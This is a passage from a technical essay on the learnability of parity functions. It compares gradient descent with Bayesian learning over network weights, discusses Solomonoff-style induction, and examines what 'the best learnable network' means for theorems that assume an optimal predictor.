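The gap between the best small network and the best learnable one is specific to gradient training when the labels are clean, since Gaussian elimination can learn the parities that gradient descent cannot. No efficient method is known for learning them when some labels are flipped.

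### The order of limits

Whether enough training closes the gap between the best learnable network and the best small one depends on which quantities grow. If n and k stay fixed, the loss on a parity falls to 0.47 after a large enough number of steps t. This agrees with the experiments on small parities, but on other targets gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum.

Now let the problem grow along with the budget. Suppose k = log₂ n and the developer can afford n⁴ steps with one example each. Using the conjectured n^(k−1) and ignoring constants:

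| n | k | Budget, n⁴ | Steps needed, n^(k−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 65,536 | 4,096 |
| 32 | 5 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 64 | 6 | 17 million | 1.1 billion |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |

The developer solves the first problem easily and the second barely. From the third problem on, the loss stays near 1 bit. Multiplying the budget by 64 would solve the third problem, but any budget that is a fixed power of n becomes too small as n grows. So the loss approaches 0.47 bits if n is fixed and the budget grows, and 1 bit if n grows and the budget is polynomial in n.

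Real training fits neither case neatly, because a large data set contains patterns of many difficulties at once. As an illustration, suppose that each example belongs to one of 50 tasks. Task k is a clean parity of k hidden bits out of 100, it makes up a share of about 2^(−k) of the data, and additional input bits identify the task. Learning the first K tasks then takes roughly 100^(K−1) × 2^K steps, again ignoring constants:

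| Tasks learned | Remaining loss in bits | Hidden units that suffice | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 9 | 80,000 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 20 | 3.2 billion |
| 10 | 0.001 | 65 | 10²¹ |

On a large enough scale, the loss follows a power law, t^(−0.13), halving with each 200-fold increase in training, with no visible floor. In the limit, scaling approaches the best possible predictor, but after 3.2 billion steps the loss is still 30 times what 65 hidden units could achieve, and a larger network would not help much.

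### Bayesian learning over the weights

Unlike gradient descent, Bayesian learning doesn't need to move a single set of weights along a path. It starts with a probability distribution over all settings of the weights, called the prior, and multiplies the probability of each setting by how well that setting explains the examples. Rescaling the results gives the posterior, which is used to make predictions. In the simplest case, this is like drawing random networks until one fits the data.

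Vaintrob and Hänni (2026) study Bayesian learners with a fixed number of layers in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*. They prove that a learner of infinite width can learn a function of n bits from polynomially many examples exactly when some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, approximates the function well. The same condition applies to learners of polynomial width, so making the width infinite doesn't change which functions can be learned from polynomially many examples.

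The proof measures a function's difficulty by its reduced entropy. If a random network of width N matches the function with probability e^(−rN), the reduced entropy is r, a cost per hidden unit. Two constructions relate r to the size of the smallest suitable network:

- Cloning turns a small network into a wide one. For example, 51 hidden units become 51,000 if each has a thousand near-copies, and with the right scaling the output barely changes. Each copy has to meet a number of constraints that depends only on the small network, so the cost per unit does not grow with the width.
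- Subsampling turns a wide network into a small one. It keeps polynomially many hidden units chosen at random, preserves the few directions in which the data shaped them, and fills the rest with fresh random noise. The small network then agrees closely with the wide one on every input.

Vaintrob and Hänni use a prior with "mean-field" scaling, in which the output is an average over hidden units that adapt to the data. Under the alternative "lazy" scaling, an infinitely wide network behaves like a method with fixed features, and such methods need more than polynomially many examples to learn parities.

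Small networks can compute parities, so the Bayesian learner can learn them. *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, an online discussion of the result, concludes that Bayesian learning succeeds on the parity of 1,000 bits, where gradient descent fails. It also reports that training on every partial parity in a binary tree works in practice. With 16 bits, the network first learned parities of 4 and 8 bits in its early layers and then combined them.

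The exponents in the theorem's polynomial bounds grow with the number of layers, and the units must have bounded outputs, which excludes ordinary ReLUs. The bounds apply to the number of examples, not computing time, and Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that practical training finds the posterior.

### The size of the Bayesian advantage

A second result makes it possible to put a number on the difference. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, considers a Bayesian learner that predicts N labels one after another, starting from a uniform prior over a finite box of weights. For any reference network in the box,

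total loss ≤ C + N·ε + total loss of the reference network.

Here ε is a tolerance that can take any value, and C is the number of bits needed to single out the networks whose log-probabilities all agree with the reference network's to within ε. These networks fill a fraction 2^(−C) of the box.

For example, a network with 51 ReLUs and about 5,200 weights can compute a noisy parity of 50 bits out of 100. Using 32 bits per weight is precise enough for ε = 0.01, so C is at most about 170,000 bits. Over ten million examples, the first two terms add up to 270,000 bits, or 0.027 bits per example. The Bayesian learner's average loss is therefore at most 0.50 bits, while the loss from ordinary gradient training would still be near 1 bit.

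Unlike most results on Bayesian learning in neural networks, this bound does not assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, so it also applies when the inputs change over time.

The learner is impractical to compute directly because, at 32 bits per weight, there are about 2^170,000 settings to consider. A general shortcut is unlikely, with or without gradients, because an efficient algorithm that matched the learner's predictions on noisy parities would solve learning parity with noise (LPN), which cryptographers assume is hard.

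### Deep learning as cheap Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction is a method of prediction from the 1960s. It runs every possible program, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates the weights as data arrive. No computer can carry it out exactly. Bushnaq analyses a version with limits on each program's length, memory and running time. If a 1,000-bit program within these limits predicts well, the method's total loss exceeds that program's by at most 1,000 bits, however long the data sequence is.

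Bushnaq's bounds for programs and for networks have the same form, which suggests an explanation of deep learning. A short program leaves most of a fixed-length code free to vary, so many codes implement it. Similarly, a function that needs few of a network's weights leaves the others free, and so occupies a large share of weight space. A learner that picks at random among the weights that fit the data will tend to pick a simple function. On this view, training is a tractable approximation to Solomonoff induction.

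Some evidence fits this account. Networks large enough to memorise random labels still generalise well on real ones. Researchers have also found compact algorithms inside some trained networks. For example, a small transformer trained on addition modulo 113 first memorises its examples. Later it uses a method that its training data did not describe, representing the numbers as angles and adding them with trigonometric identities, and its accuracy on new sums rises from chance to nearly perfect.

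Parity shows that the size of the target region in weight space cannot fully explain whether a learner succeeds. A given parity function occupies the same share of weight space for every learner, and that share is large enough for the Bayesian learner to find the function from a moderate number of examples, yet gradient descent fails. Gradient descent also needs a path to the region along which the gradient is informative.

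This affects which solutions to expect, even on tasks that networks do learn. One layer of k + 1 ReLUs can compute a k-bit parity, but a network trained on partial results learns a tree of smaller parities. Both solutions have zero loss on clean labels. If training generally needs intermediate stages, trained networks may contain solutions that are more modular and less compact than we would expect if training favored simple ones.

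Defenders of the comparison can reply that a learner can make large changes through many small steps. It can learn rules about what to try next, and it can work on an easier version of a problem before returning to the original. Over a long period, its behaviour may look nothing like a local search. This is plausible for a system that chooses its own problems or data, but plain training on a fixed stream of random parity examples provides no easier version to start from.

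A related hypothesis describes deep learning as program synthesis, a search for simple programs built from small parts. Two large gaps remain. Programs are discrete and weights are continuous, so the hypothesis needs a definition of which program a given set of weights implements. It also needs to explain how gradient descent finds good programs without trying exponentially many. One suggestion is that programs with shared parts lie close together in weight space, with simpler ones on the way to more complex ones. Staircase functions have this structure, unlike isolated parities, but nobody has turned the suggestion into a general theorem.

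The step from networks to programs is also incomplete. Bushnaq conjectures that induction over programs can match Bayesian learning over any network, apart from a penalty for describing the network's architecture. The converse is probably false for arbitrary architectures. Transformers that write a chain of thought can simulate programs, but the converse is unproved even for them, because weights that the simulated program does not use can still interfere with it.

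It is also unclear whether exact Bayesian learning would do better than SGD on ordinary data. Nobody can run it on a large network, and the success of SGD is weak evidence about such a different procedure. The two can differ completely on some tasks and agree on others. On modular addition, for example, narrow networks trained by SGD and infinitely wide Bayesian networks arrive at the same trigonometric method.

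### How much the choice of architecture and batch size can change

SGD with small batches and enough precision can imitate any efficient learning algorithm on a specially built network, so the parity proofs do not rule out that a different architecture, optimiser or batch size could help gradient descent. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the statistical query (SQ) bounds apply most cleanly to noisy gradient descent on the full data distribution.

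A bound by Singhal and colleagues shows how much depends on precision. They write that SQ lower bounds transfer directly to SGD, but their theorem concerns a version that updates one weight at a time and rounds each example's slope to b bits. To get fewer than a quarter of the labels wrong on every k-bit parity, this version needs on the order of √N/2^b fresh examples, where N is the number of possible subsets. For 50 bits out of 100, ignoring constants:

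| Bits of precision | Fresh examples needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 trillion |
| 16 | 4.8 billion |
| 24 | 19 million |
| 32 | 74,000 |

At 32 bits, the bound is too weak to rule out success in a practical training run. An ordinary network may still fail, but this theorem cannot explain why.

The sweeping claim is closer to the truth when labels are noisy, though for a different reason. If learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard, no efficient algorithm can learn a large noisy parity from random examples, so there is no such algorithm for SGD to simulate.

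### Whether real data resemble parity

Parity is an extreme case because knowing only some of the hidden bits doesn't help predict the label. Small departures from exact parity can remove the difficulty. Suppose that a noisy label depends on the parity of 10 hidden bits out of 100, but that each hidden bit also has a slight effect of its own, making label 1 two percentage points more likely when the bit is on. Each hidden bit then has a correlation of 0.02 with the label, and about 60,000 examples are enough to distinguish these correlations clearly from noise. The learner then only has to find the likely label for each of the 1,024 patterns of the hidden bits. Without the slight effects, the estimate was 10¹⁸ examples.

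Furman and colleagues argue that practical targets must have some property that worst-case targets lack, since deep learning usually works. Slight effects of this kind are one candidate for that property. But a model's overall success does not show that every part of its task has the property, because a model can have low average loss and still miss many rare patterns.

Ordinary text contains functions that behave like parity. The last digit of a 13-digit ISBN, the number that identifies a book, is a check digit. The first twelve digits are multiplied alternately by 1 and 3 and added together, and the check digit is the digit that brings the total to a multiple of 10. For 978-0-306-40615, the sum is 93, so the check digit is 7. If any one of the twelve digits is unknown and equally likely to take each value, the check digit is also equally likely to take each value. A predictor that applies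 the whole rule lowers its loss by up to 3.3 bits per ISBN, but one that applies only part of it may not lower its loss at all.

The same body of text also explains how to calculate check digits, often with worked examples and code, so a language model need not discover the rule from a list of ISBNs. These explanations are the best reason to expect real training to do better than the parity theorems suggest, since partial results can make a hard function easy to learn. But text contains the steps only for procedures that someone has already written down, so it won't explain regularities that nobody has noticed.

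A trained model can also run a learning algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination, in the steps it writes out, so gradient descent only has to teach it the general method. Those steps count as part of the predictor, so a fair comparison has to allow the best predictor the same running time. Within that limit, the system could reduce its loss from 1 bit to 0 on clean labels, but it could not reach 0.47 bits on large noisy parities if learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard.

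More speculatively, pretraining on varied text might give a network internal circuits that help later SGD steps learn parities directly. Proofs using specially built networks show that weights can support this kind of learning, but no one knows whether ordinary pretraining ever produces such weights.

### What "the best learnable network" means

The compute-bounded optimum depends on the data distribution and the size limit. The learnability-bounded optimum depends on much more, including the starting weights and the order of the examples, either of which can decide whether a network learns a parity. The optimiser and the supervision matter too:

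- **Optimiser:** *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* alters the gradient of the hidden layer. In its tests on parities of 2 to 4 bits, networks typically generalised after only a few passes through the data, earlier than with ordinary gradient descent.
- **Supervision:** *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* describes a task that requires learning three-bit parities in sequences of length L. Revealing one of the three bits cuts the number of examples needed from order L² to order L, a thousandfold saving when L = 1,000.

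Taking the minimum over all training procedures does not solve the problem. For any single target, one "procedure" ignores the data and returns the best network of size s, which makes the learnability-bounded optimum equal to L\*(s). To exclude this, the definition needs a collection of targets and a procedure chosen before anyone draws the target:

V(t) = the minimum, over procedures A that take at most t steps, of the average of L_A over all targets.

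For random clean parities of n bits, V(t) falls to 0 once t reaches about n³, because an algorithm can find the subset by Gaussian elimination and then write down the network. For noisy parities, V(t) stays near 1 bit for every polynomial budget if learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard. If A must be gradient training of an ordinary network, V(t) stays near 1 bit in both cases.

SGD on a specially built network can imitate any efficient learner, so anyone stating a limit specific to deep learning has to specify the family of networks, the initialisation, the batch size and the precision.

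The same question applies to measures of information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines epiplexity as the structural information that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, measured as the information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data within that limit. Specifying which 50 of 100 bits a parity depends on takes about 96 bits. Given enough labelled examples, those 96 bits count as structure if the limit applies only to running the model. If the observer must also find the model within the limit, noisy labels may look completely random.

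The learnability-bounded optimum is thus well defined for a given procedure, budget, set of targets and form of supervision, but deep learning as a whole has no single such optimum. Developers keep changing their methods and data, so the loss that training can reach may fall even when network size and the number of steps stay the same.

### Theorems that assume an optimal predictor

Some theoretical arguments assume that training produces an optimal predictor, then derive what it must represent or how it must behave. Parity shows that this assumption can fail badly, though it does not refute the theorems themselves. On the noisy parity, the trained network's loss is 0.53 bits higher than the same network would have with different weights. A theorem about the Bayes-optimal or compute-bounded predictor therefore applies to this network only if it also covers predictors that are far from optimal.

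Allowing for a small error in a theorem helps only if the conclusion still holds with that error. Suppose a theorem applies to every predictor whose average loss is within 0.001 bits of the optimum. A network can meet this condition while ignoring a pattern that would reduce its loss by one bit on one example in a thousand. If the theorem's conclusion is about behaviour on those rare examples, a low average loss does not guarantee it.

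The assumption can also be impossible to check efficiently. Suppose training has stalled at a loss of 1 bit. The labels may be coin flips, in which case the network is already optimal, or they may come from a noisy parity, in which case L\*(s) is 0.47. If LPN is hard, no efficient test can use the data to distinguish these cases. Neither a flat loss curve nor the failure of many different training methods can settle the question.

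Simplified models of training can leave out this problem. Furman and colleagues point out that a kernel method, which uses fixed features, predicts by comparing each new input with the training examples. Running such a predictor therefore takes about as much computation as learning it, so the method cannot represent a function that takes little computation to run but much more to learn. Deep linear networks, another common model, can represent only linear functions, none of which are hard to learn. A proof that training finds the optimum in either model does not apply to networks that can compute parity.

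Theorems about trained networks could instead start from a weaker assumption, for example that no simple function of the input still correlates with the network's errors. Gradient descent is more likely to meet this condition, because a strong remaining correlation can provide a gradient. A network that fails to learn a large parity also meets it, because its errors have no noticeable correlation with any parity of a few bits. Conclusions from this assumption would therefore hold even when training falls far short of the best small network.
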